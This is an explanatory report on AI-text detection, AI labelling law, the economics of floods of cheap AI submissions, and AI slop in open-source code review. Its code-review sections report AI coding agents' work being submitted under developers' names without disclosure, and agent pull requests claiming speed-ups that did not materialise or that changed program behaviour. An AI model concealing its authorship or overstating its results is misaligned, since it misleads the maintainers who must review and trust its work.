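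Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this limit applies to a single sample, and that a detector can combine several. If d is the distance between human and machine text for one sample, the distance for n independent samples from one source is at least 1 − 2e^(−nd²/2). When d is 0.2, about 150 samples raise the distance to 0.9, enough for 90 per cent sensitivity at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Adding samples improves detection unless d is zero.

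Both results are correct, so the practical disagreement is about the size of d and how many samples are available. Sentences in one essay are not independent, and a text may mix human and AI sentences. A platform can collect hundreds of posts from one spam account, but a magazine editor may have only one story from a new writer.

So far d, the difference between AI and human writing, seems to be large for ordinary AI output. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could name the company behind 98 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, which would be impossible if those models wrote like people in general. The detectors' accuracy on 200 stories from after their training was at most 3.4 per cent lower than on the benchmark's other fiction. These results count against So and Long's expectation that better models will erase the traces of AI writing,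 at least for now. But Epoch AI's imitation test is a warning that a model can move closer to human writing without improving, by copying one person's style.

### False flags

Whether someone should trust a flag depends on how much AI material there is to find. Take 10,000 items and a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-positive rate:

| Share that is AI-made | Correct flags | AI items missed | False flags | Chance that a flag is correct |
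|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 99 | 48% |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 95 | 83% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 50 | 99% |

About half of the same detector's flags are wrong when AI material is rare, but almost all are right when it is common. The detector also misses ten times as much AI material when AI's share is 50 per cent as when it is 5 per cent. With the 7 per cent false-positive rate of Madler's structural classifier, the 5 per cent row would have about 655 false flags, more than the number of AI items.

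Pangram falsely flagged none of 9,687 texts, which is much better than the table assumes. A sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 0.03 per cent, or around three false flags among 9,500 human-written items. The benchmark is also easier than real-world use, because Desai and colleagues left out non-English text and pages they suspected of containing machine-translated or AI-written material.

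Detectors wrongly flag some writers more often than others. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English-proficiency essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of these essays, but they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, which makes their text predictable. Newer classifiers do not rely on predictability alone, so the 2023 figure is weak evidence about them. But *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on a new detector, still warns of false flags for non-native speakers, people who write in minority dialects and anyone with an unusual style.

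An average false-positive rate can hide serious unfairness. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of texts by most writers but 10.5 per cent of texts by the other 5 per cent, its overall rate is still 1 per cent. A student in the second group who hands in 20 essays would get about two false flags on average.

An accusation can also be unpleasant for a writer who is later cleared. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The writer was cleared of misconduct before winning. Desai and colleagues defend Granta's method as only a few months early. But a detector's score is an estimate of a text's origin, and *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) argues that the score alone cannot establish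 it. Pangram, for example, states in its documentation that AI translations are outside its tool's scope.

### What labelling law requires

China's AI labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put a visible or audible label on output that could mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's data. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If there is none, the platform marks the item as possibly AI when the uploader declares it AI-made, and as suspected AI when the platform's own tools find traces of AI generation. A false detection by those tools therefore publicly labels a person's work as suspected AI.

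In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide generative AI must put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video it generates. Source code and tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. Businesses and other professional users must visibly label deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of people, places or events. They must also label AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance (a spell-check does not count) or an editor controls and takes responsibility for it. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

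The law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes one narrow delay to the AI Act's marking requirement, for systems that were already on the market. That delay ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The delay that received more attention, to December 2027, applies to high-risk AI systems, which a different part of the Act covers.

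California's AI Transparency Act also began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it covers only images, audio and video. The original version, described in Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), applied to systems with more than a million monthly users and required their providers to offer an optional visible label. An amendment that became law on 30 September removed the user threshold and the requirement to offer a visible label, according to the text published by the news organisation CalMatters. Providers must now embed a hidden disclosure where technically feasible and offer a free tool for checking it. Large platforms are due to start detecting and displaying these hidden disclosures in January 2027, and camera makers must offer their own disclosures from 2028.

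There is little evidence yet on how well companies are complying, partly because the European rule for older systems is only days old. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text now carries a watermark, though in six older ones the mark may be unreliable under some settings. The company offers a free public checker for files, but its text detector is open only to some business customers and selected organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, so ordinary readers and volunteer maintainers can't use it. Text from a freely downloadable model can't be identified this way if whoever runs the model leaves the watermark out.

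### Origin is not quality

Even a perfect detector would let through bad human work and flag good AI work. Suppose a website receives 10,000 articles, half of them AI-made, and 20 per cent of the AI articles and 70 per cent of the human ones are good. If the website used a perfect detector to block everything AI-made, it would reject 1,000 good articles and publish 1,500 bad ones. Readers would still benefit, because the share of bad articles would fall from 55 to 30 per cent. But that benefit depends on AI articles being worse on average, and it shrinks as models improve or as more people check AI output before publishing it.

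Some rules already depend on more than whether AI produced the text. The EU's exemption for reviewed text depends on whether a knowledgeable person has examined the substance, and Willison similarly objects to unreviewed output. Google's policy on mass-produced pages, which Madler quotes, covers pages made mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or machines wrote them. Applying either rule requires judging purpose or care, which AI detectors cannot do.

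## Why does cheap production overwhelm reviewers, and what restores the balance?

Submitting something pays when the chance of acceptance times the reward exceeds the cost of making it. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) applies a version of this rule to people who send worthless papers to academic journals. Suppose a company pays $500 for a report of a security flaw, and a worthless report has a 1 in 200 chance of fooling the reviewer. That report is worth $2.50 to its sender on average. Few people will spend three hours writing one for that amount, but if a language model writes it for ten cents, the sender gains $2.40 on average and has a reason to send hundreds more.

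People submit worthless work because reviewers make mistakes and senders misjudge their own chances. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey at a large computer science conference where the median author expected a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, when the true rate was about 25 per cent. Reviewers also make more mistakes when they have too much to read. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) summarises Liu and Tan's model of a "review death spiral", in which these mistakes make acceptance more random, so people with weaker papers try their luck and add to the overload.

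### A hundred hours of reviewing

The figures in this table are also invented. Reviewers have 100 hours, each item takes them an hour, and they make no mistakes about the items they read.

| Case | Submissions | Good ones | Items read | Acceptances | Good ones never read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Flood, read at random | 300 | 45 | 100 | 15 | 30 |
| Flood, with a screen | 300 | 45 | 92 | 40 | 5 |
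| Bigger flood, same screen | 1,000 | 45 | 100 | 17 | 28 |

In the second case, people produce more good work, but reviewers find half as much of it as they did before because they get through only a third of the queue. A good submission's chance of acceptance falls from 100% to one in three.

The screen in the third case keeps 90 per cent of the good items and drops 80 per cent of the bad ones. The reviewers can finish the 92 or so items that remain, and they accept about 40. However, the screen also drops about five good items before a reviewer sees them.

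With 1,000 submissions, the same screen lets through about 232 items, and the reviewers are back to picking at random. A screen solves the problem only if

kG + (1 − d)B ≤ H

where G and B are the numbers of good and bad submissions, k is the share of good ones that the screen keeps, d is the share of bad ones that it drops, and H is the number of items the reviewers can read. To meet this condition with 955 bad submissions, the screen would have to drop about 94 per cent of them. So a screen that never improves only buys time while the number of bad submissions keeps growing.

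### Lemons and signals

Good work can also disappear because its makers give up. The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how a similar process drives good cars out of the used-car market. Sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price for an average car. Owners of the best cars then leave the market, which lowers the average quality, and buyers offer even less.

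Suppose owners value their cars at anywhere from nothing to $10,000, spread evenly, and buyers value any car at 20 per cent more than its owner does but can't tell good cars from bad. The average car is worth $5,000 to its owner, so buyers offer $6,000. Owners of cars worth more than that withdraw, the average drops to $3,000, and the next offer is $3,600. The market shrinks towards nothing, although selling any car would have left both sides better off. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) treats this process as a falling ceiling on quality and derives the payment rate that prevents a complete collapse. In this example, preventing it would require buyers to value cars at twice what their owners do.

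Bichler and Gopal find a similar danger for journals, app stores and others that certify quality. In their model, the value of an endorsement is proportional to the genuine share of everything endorsed. If a journal accepts 40 genuine papers and 10 junk ones, its endorsement loses a fifth of its value. Some genuine authors then stop submitting, which lowers the genuine share further. Beyond a certain amount of junk, genuine submissions stop suddenly instead of dwindling. This result is theoretical and does not show how close any real journal is to that point.

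Honest sellers in Akerlof's market need a costly signal, and the economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how such a signal can work in hiring. Suppose a job is worth $50 to an applicant, and a tailored letter costs a strong applicant $10 of effort and a weak one $60. Only strong applicants will write the letter, so employers can identify them by it even if nobody needs its contents. If AI cuts the cost to $1 for everyone, weak applicants will write it too, and employers will learn nothing from it.

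Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and had budgets of $30 to $250. A language model scored letters from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they fitted the job. The site's click records also showed how long most applicants took to apply after opening the advertisement.

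Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting their price by $26. Employers had good reason to prefer better letters. Applicants who wrote them had usually spent longer on them, even if only two minutes instead of one, and those who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

By the spring and summer of 2024, the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and letters written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9. The typical job attracted 63 applications, up from 29. Employers now valued a better letter only as much as a $15 cut in price, and the score no longer predicted whether the freelancer would do the job well. Among letters written with the AI tool, applicants who spent more time had lower scores. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see how long applicants had spent.

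To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removed the letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers gained slightly, because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires. The actual effect by 2024 was probably smaller, because the simulation treats letters as worthless, while real letters had kept more than half of their value to applicants.

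Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that employers on the same website gave more weight to past work there as letters lost their value. Over six months, they found no change in wages or in the overall rate at which employers and freelancers matched. That doesn't contradict the simulation, since employers can fill just as many jobs with less able people. Past work may also be a poor replacement for letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics employers can see explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability, and newcomers have no past work to show.

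Other evidence suggests that polish is losing its value. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites research on scientific manuscripts that linked more sophisticated writing to a higher chance of publication for papers written by humans but a lower chance for papers written with AI help. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most, but this did not get them more interviews, because AI mainly improved standard passages that matter little to recruiters. In an interview for Empiricrafting, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, however, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can either blur or sharpen the difference between strong and weak candidates, depending on the conditions. It might sharpen the difference if, for example, able people also get more out of the tools.

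### Review time as a commons

Even if reviewers could recognise bad work after a minute's reading, senders would still have a reason to send too much of it. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) compares this to Garrett Hardin's tragedy of the commons. Each herder on a shared pasture keeps all the profit from an extra cow but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so the herders add cows until they ruin the pasture. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time and expertise. The sender of the worthless security report gains $2.40 by using up an hour of somebody else's time.

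The comparison draws on the same researchers' earlier analysis of 1,154 posts about AI slop from Reddit and Hacker News. One developer reported that their team had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. People who complain online are not a representative sample of developers, so the posts describe the burden without showing how common it is.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that sustained shared resources with rules they made themselves, contrary to Hardin's view that ruin was the natural outcome. Baltes and colleagues translate her principles into rules for software projects. Contributors would state which AI tools they used, what they checked by hand and how they tested the change. Riskier changes would need more evidence. Maintainers would send back incomplete work and restrict people who repeatedly broke the rules. The same requirements would apply to human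 and AI-made work, so a project wouldn't need an AI detector.

The weak point is that the members of Ostrom's communities would need the resource again. Someone who sends a single pull request to improve a CV has little to lose from a ban, especially if opening another account is free. Baltes and colleagues accept that projects need help from the platforms that host them, and want projects to measure review effort before and after adopting the rules.

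### What each remedy costs, and to whom

A fee raises the sender's cost. In the invented example, charging $5 per report would turn the sender's average gain of $2.40 into a loss of $2.60. A deposit that the company returns for every sound report deters worthless reports almost as well, and careful senders get their money back. But Fourie (2026) points out in *The Price of Submission* that people still need the money up front. He also shows that charging only successful authors does little to deter hopeless attempts, because people who expect to fail don't expect to pay.

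Fourie found that 113 of 500 leading economics journals charged for submission in July 2026, typically about $143. The share was 68 per cent among the top 50 and 2 per cent among the bottom 50. A fee at one journal may only send papers to the next lower-ranked journal. If half of all rejected authors try again, up to a limit of five journals, each paper is submitted 1.94 times on average, and if all of them try again it can be submitted five times. A fee therefore saves reviewers' time overall only if some authors give up sooner or choose journals that use fewer reviewers.

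Fees are hardest on people who can't afford them and have no employer to pay them. Suppose, in Lawford's model, that every author has eight drafts of varying quality and half the authors are twice as sensitive to fees as the rest. A fee high enough to hold submissions to an average of two per author would exclude the whole fee-sensitive half, however good their best drafts were. Discounts help, and 88 of the journals in Fourie's census offered them to authors in low-income countries.

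A platform could also return the fees to creators as prizes. In the game-theoretic model in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025), this leads creators to make better content. But the model assumes that the platform can measure quality directly, and a platform that could do that would have much less trouble with slop.

Organisations can instead remove the reward, as the software project curl did when it ended its payments for security reports in January 2026. Senders pay nothing up front, but honest researchers lose their pay, including newcomers who would have used it to get started. Other rewards remain, such as a long list of contributions on a public profile.

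Adjusting payments has limits too. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a platform that sets rules for paying creators who all have access to the same AI. In the model, some creators use the AI under any payment rule, and the mix of content is always distorted unless the AI matches the ideal mix exactly. The paper calls this result "AI-slop", although it concerns the kinds of content people make more than the quality of each item.

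Caps limit the number of submissions per person. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has allowed each submitter two a month since 1 October 2026, after submissions nearly doubled in two years. Lawford argues for caps because they make authors choose which drafts to submit. If an author's drafts vary evenly in value between 0 and 1 and the cap is two, the best two average 0.86 when the author has ten drafts and 0.93 when the author has twenty. Under a cap, easier drafting therefore improves what reviewers see, as long as authors can tell which of their drafts are best. Some evidence suggests they can. At one machine-learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

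Caps on submissions per person are the remedy that treats newcomers best, because everyone gets the same allowance. They mainly hurt productive people with many good papers, who would do better under a fee if everyone could afford it equally. However, a cap does not limit the number of senders, and it is easy to evade where one person can open many accounts.

Filtering by reputation or invitation puts nearly all of the burden on newcomers. A reviewer who reads only known names saves a great deal of time but misses all the good work by strangers. The problem grows when AI attracts new senders. On Freelancer.com, people who had never won a job there sent 12.5 per cent of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7 per cent afterwards. Baltes and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which maintainers may ask first-time contributors to explain their changes in person. This takes some of the newcomers'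 time but still gives them a hearing.

Submitters can also do some of the reviewing. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that researchers who submit papers sort short summaries of each other's work, ten in an hour, and that only the better papers go on to a full review. Because submitters do the sorting, the capacity for this first stage grows with the number of submissions. Twenty people sort each paper, which takes about two hours of their combined time. In simulations, papers ranked between the top 3 and the top 10 per cent still got in 90.5 per cent of the time when the sorting was twice as noisy as a full review, and 85.8 per cent of the time when it was three times as noisy. Nobody has measured how noisy such sorting is, and people might mark down their rivals unless the organisers keep competing papers apart.

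Ranking after publication lets everything be published first, then leaves readers or an algorithm to decide what rises. Newcomers can publish freely but start without an audience, and the public does the sorting unpaid. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models the search burden on everyone as β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the volume of AI content and β and η set how heavy the burden is. Uploaders ignore this burden because it falls on everyone else. In the model, welfare can fall even if AI companies settle every copyright dispute, which is an argument for regulating volume as well as ownership. Because the burden grows logarithmically, each extra item adds less to it than the last, so a platform already full of slop gains little from a small reduction.

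### When cheaper screening wins

AI makes reading less work, as well as writing. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) makes the strongest case for relying on it, calling review without AI "a strategy for certain defeat" because the number of scientific claims keeps rising while human reviewers' hours stay fixed. It proposes that AI run a paper's code and repeat its experiments instead of imitating a reviewer's opinion. Its conclusion that collapse is otherwise inevitable goes too far, since fees and caps can slow the flow of claims. Unlike those remedies, though, a good AI screen gives reviewers more hours.

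In Achim's model, an editor can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good its author is. Ambitious work is hard for weak researchers to imitate, so it serves as a signal of ability. When papers become easier to produce, the editor has to demand more ambitious work to tell strong researchers from weak ones, and reviewers then need more time to check it. Beyond a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers also volunteer less time, because more of it goes on weak papers. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge or the time reviewers volunteer.

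AI screens can detect some kinds of quality. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found that AI reviewers' judgements gave a useful signal of accept-or-reject decisions at two large machine-learning conferences, and that the signal was stronger with better models. Bichler and Gopal describe a less encouraging experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, in which AI agents founded their own journal. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. With those error rates, screening the hypothetical flood of 300 submissions would leave reviewers with about 17 acceptances, barely better than the 15 they would get by reading at random. Sixteen drafts is a small sample, but the result shows why k, the share of good work that survives the screen, matters as much as the share of bad work it catches.

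Senders can also use AI to get past the screen. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) models authors who can put in effort to repair any flaw a screen would catch. When repairs take little enough effort, everyone makes them and the screen passes everything. This is good if the repairs actually improve the work. A bug fix that passes a thorough test does much of what the maintainer wanted, but an essay without factual errors can still be pointless.

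Bichler and Gopal distinguish flawed work from work that is sound but trivial. A check for errors catches only the first kind. In their model, how valuable a tool for judging importance is compared with a tool for finding errors depends on how common each kind of work is. If a journal receives 200 sound but trivial papers and 100 flawed ones, a small improvement in judging importance saves twice as much reviewing time as the same improvement in finding errors, provided that both discourage submitters equally. As AI gets better at avoiding mistakes, a larger share of these submissions will be sound but trivial, and error checks will help less.

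Baltes and colleagues note that an AI reviewer can add more work than it saves if a human has to confirm every comment. They recommend AI for tasks whose results people can verify quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports or testing a contributor's claim. They would let it act alone only after a project has measured its error rate. Reviewers may also use AI to avoid reading submissions. In the model in *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), once AI becomes good enough at writing plausible reports, more people may agree to review while fewer of them evaluate the work.

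## What has happened to code review in open-source projects?

When an outsider sends a pull request to an open-source project, automated checks build the program and run its tests. If those pass, a maintainer reads the code, asks questions and requests corrections before deciding whether to accept it. Besides working, the change has to suit the rest of the program, and the maintainer often has to look after it for years because many contributors never come back.

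Obviously broken code is quick to reject because automated checks usually catch it. A change that looks right but isn't can take hours to review, because the reviewer has to work out what it is for, why its author chose that approach and what it might break elsewhere. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 239 people with experience of code review for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call this extra work "reviewability debt". They point out that even a correct change is hard to review if it comes without an explanation, evidence of testing or an author who answers questions.

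Maintainers sometimes merge AI-written changes that don't work as promised. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 changes meant to make software faster, all proposed by AI coding agents, which are programs that write, test and submit code with little human help. They re-ran 30 of the changes that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the promised gain, three fell short of it, and nine brought no measurable gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover.

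### How much more is there to review?

In January 2023, developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month on GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source projects. By June 2026 the figure was over 90 million, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. But these figures count only accepted changes, many of which never needed a reviewer. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, checked 2,019 pull requests from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The person who opened the pull request also merged it in 95 per cent of cases, and 90 per cent had no approval from anyone else. So the growth on GitHub mostly reflects people producing more code, and it is a poor guide to how much work from strangers maintainers have to read.

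*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from DDoS attacks, which flood a website with requests until it stops responding. The study covers 294 established, active GitHub projects with at least 5,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. From 2023 to 2025 these projects received 1.2 million pull requests and 0.8 million issues, the entries in a project's public list of bugs and requests.

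The researchers used a Bayesian structural time-series model to estimate what 2025 would have looked like without AI. The model takes one weekly series, such as the number of pull requests, calculates its usual level and variation from 2023 and 2024 data, and projects it through 2025. The estimated effect of AI is the gap between this projection (the counterfactual) and the actual figures.

| Contributors | Pull requests, against the projection | Share merged, against the projection |
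|---|---|---|
| All | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| Recurring | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time | +5.8% | −18.2% |

One-time contributors are people who sent a project exactly one pull request or issue. The 18 per cent fall in their merge rate is relative, and equals 9 percentage points. This implies that projects merged about 41 per cent of these pull requests, when the model predicted about 50 per cent.

The extra volume came mostly from people the projects already knew. Of about 520 extra pull requests a week, recurring contributors sent about 497 and one-time contributors about 25. Kibana, a data-analysis tool made by the company Elastic, received 181 more a week in 2025 than in 2024, equal to about a third of the excess. The figures also imply that about 50 more one-time pull requests a week went unmerged than expected, or one per project every six weeks, which is a minor nuisance for the average project.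 If maintainers were overwhelmed by strangers' pull requests, either the problem was concentrated in a few projects or most of it came after the data end in December 2025.

The method also can't show that AI caused the changes. AI tools reached every project at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare with, and the model counts everything unusual in 2025 as an effect of AI, including the projects' own reactions. If maintainers start closing newcomers' pull requests unread, newcomers' merge rate falls even when their code is no worse.

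Afroz and colleagues tested the model by pretending that the change had come in January 2024. They found no false effect on pull requests, which is reassuring, but they checked only the totals and not one-time contributors, where the fall was largest. They did find false effects on issues, so the study's results on issues are weak.

The merge rates in the table are also inconsistent. The overall rate fell by less than the rate in either group, which shouldn't happen when the mix of contributors hardly changed. This is probably because the model projected each series separately. The mismatch is about two percentage points, so it probably doesn't account for the nine-point fall for one-time contributors, but it does make the decimals unreliable.

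### Counting the word "slop"

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) tried to count slop directly in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*. Maintainers often tag or rename the pull requests they consider slop, so the researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for titles and labels containing terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing 173 false matches, they were left with 1,786 pull requests in 76 projects.

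The first dates from July 2024, and for the next year there were at most five a month. There were 13 in September 2025, 50 in October and 62 in January 2026. The count reached 342 in May 2026 and stayed near that level in June (327) and July (335). Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454 and Click, a toolkit for building command-line programs, had 291, together 42 per cent of the total. Half of the 76 projects had fewer than five.

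Most of these pull requests were small, and the typical one changed 37 lines in two files. Two-thirds pointed to an issue that the project had listed, and only 14 per cent disclosed AI use at the outset. Maintainers typically closed the ones they rejected within about six hours. They merged fewer than 1 per cent, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the pull requests, because maintainers mostly apply the label to work they are already rejecting.

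This count can rise because there is more slop, because more projects use the label or because maintainers apply it more freely. The word was spreading at the time, and 14 projects had their first labelled pull request in May 2026, the most in any month. The count also misses projects that close slop without labelling it. The 294 projects that Afroz and colleagues studied received about 35,000 pull requests a month in 2025, so 335 labelled ones a month across 10,000 projects must be far below the true number of poor submissions.

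The labels don't always refer to quality either. In 171 cases, the only reason a maintainer or bot gave was that the pull request looked AI-made, and in 439 the maintainer gave no reason. Raskin and colleagues accept that some labelled pull requests may simply be the work of inexperienced people.

Many other labels came with specific complaints. Maintainers said that 122 changes made no sense, 92 had no point, 76 duplicated another pull request and 64 did not fix the problem. The rise in labels is probably not just a change in vocabulary, since submissions by coding agents were growing quickly over the same period. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) counted fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026 among the pull requests it studied. So slop pull requests have very probably increased, but the 25-fold rise in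 labels between September 2025 and July 2026 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

### How often do agents' pull requests get merged?

Maintainers and developers merge most agent pull requests, though the rate varies between samples. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 71 per cent of 33,596 agent pull requests had been merged, with rates ranging from 43 per cent for GitHub's Copilot to 83 per cent for OpenAI's Codex. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found a rate of 61 per cent among projects with at least 500 stars. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found a rate of 77 per cent across 489 popular Python projects, using data up to November 2025.

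These rates mean little unless we know how people's pull requests fare in the same projects. Barrak and colleagues made that comparison for 349,156 pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026, all of which changed infrastructure code, the files that set up servers and networks. They also looked for silent-agent work, their term for agents' code submitted under a developer's name, by searching for traces that agents leave.

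| Who made the pull request | Number | Merged | Difference from people in the same project |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no trace of an agent | 199,343 | 78.9% | – |
| Silent agents | 27,842 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

Silent agents have the highest merge rate overall because developers tend to use them in projects that merge most things. In those projects, people's own pull requests were merged 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent elsewhere. Within a single project, both kinds of agent have merge rates 4 to 10 points lower than people do. That gap is small compared with the near-total rejection of labelled slop, so most agent submissions are clearly not what maintainers mean by slop.

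The gap may reflect the quality of the code or how reviewers react to agents. Agents' pull requests were about four times as long as people's, but adjusting for length did not remove the gap. Qi and colleagues found that a project's record of merging agents' pull requests mattered much more to whether it accepted an agent's proposed speed-up than the content of the fix did. The chance of acceptance was 33 per cent in projects that had merged a small share of earlier pull requests from any agent, and 84 per cent in those that had merged a large share.

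*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that among people who did not already own code in a project, 84.8 per cent of AI-assisted pull requests were merged, compared with 78.4 per cent of those made without AI. This does not fit easily with the idea that outsiders are sending bad AI code. However, these are raw rates, so they could reflect the same difference between projects that makes the infrastructure data misleading.

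The merge rate is also a blunt measure of an AI model's quality. Hua tested this using a US export order that, in June 2026, cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to a model that scored 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Their merge rate was only 1.4 points higher when they had the stronger model, a difference that chance could explain. Developers were already merging about 95 per cent of their pull requests, mostly without review, so better code could not raise the rate much.

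### Rules, limits and invitations

Many projects have responded by writing rules on AI use. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83 per cent allow or encourage AI-written code and 15 per cent forbid it. The Zig programming language project bans AI-written text as well as code. Two-thirds of the policies require substantial human involvement, such as testing the code and being able to explain it, and 49 per cent require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some are stricter about conversation than about code, and 28 per cent forbid contributors from using AI to write comments or replies.

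Disclosing AI use helps reviewers decide how carefully to read, but it relies on honesty and may put honest contributors at a disadvantage. Barrak and colleagues found 2.6 pull requests with undisclosed agent use for every disclosed one, and within the same project the disclosed ones were merged less often. If reviewers' reaction to the label explains some of that gap, contributors have a better chance of a merge when they don't disclose. Policies may help. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Chen and others that linked explicit AI policies to more disclosure and fuller discussion during review, though projects that write policies may differ in other ways.

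The policies also name 188 specific measures against slop. Closing pull requests quickly accounts for almost half, followed by banning users (39) and refusing fully autonomous agents (26). These measures limit the time a maintainer loses on each bad submission but do little to prevent new ones, especially from people who contribute once and leave.

GitHub gave maintainers stronger tools in February 2026. *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes an option to accept pull requests only from approved collaborators and another to turn them off entirely. The title refers to 1993, when newcomers began arriving on the early internet faster than its users could teach them the customs. The German technology site heise remarked in *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* that this was awkward because GitHub belongs to Microsoft, one of AI's most enthusiastic promoters.

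Since June 2026, projects have also been able to limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Drafts don't count towards the limit, but pull requests opened by the person's AI agent do. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub quotes grateful maintainers, including one from the software installer Homebrew, which had been getting many near-identical changes from enthusiastic users. GitHub gives no figures on the limit's effect.

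GitHub's limit probably does little about people who send one bad pull request and disappear. In the data from Raskin and colleagues, each project had labelled pull requests from about 16 people on average, or about 1,200 pairings of a person with a project. Even a lifetime limit of one per person in each project would have stopped only about a third of the 1,786 labelled pull requests. GitHub's limit would have stopped fewer, because maintainers closed most of them within hours and the sender could then open another. The monthly count was 342 in May, before the limit arrived, and 335 in July, after it, although few of these projects may have turned it on.

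Other projects restrict who may contribute. Ghostty, a terminal program created by Mitchell Hashimoto, now accepts contributions by invitation only. Contributors must disclose their use of AI, and anyone who submits slop goes on a public blocklist that other projects may consult. Hashimoto also created Vouch, a system that lets newcomers participate only after a trusted maintainer has vouched for them. A bad contributor has more to lose from a shared blocklist than from a ban by one project, but a mistaken entry could also follow an honest beginner from project to project.

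The drawing tool tldraw announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close pull requests from outside contributors. PocketBase, a database program, now accepts pull requests only from existing collaborators, but invites everyone else to open an issue with a link to their proposed fix, which keeps the idea available without adding the code to the review queue.

### Which remedies do maintainers want?

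Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers, drew up 11 remedies from their answers, and asked 229 people who work on open-source projects how likely they were to adopt each one.

| Remedy | Effort for the project | Likely or very likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated checks | Low | 73% |
| Close pull requests with obvious warning signs unread | Low | 71% |
| Check that contributors understand their own change | Medium | 67% |
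| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask for the contributor's intentions or for permission first | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky submissions, for example by account age or size | Medium | 58% |
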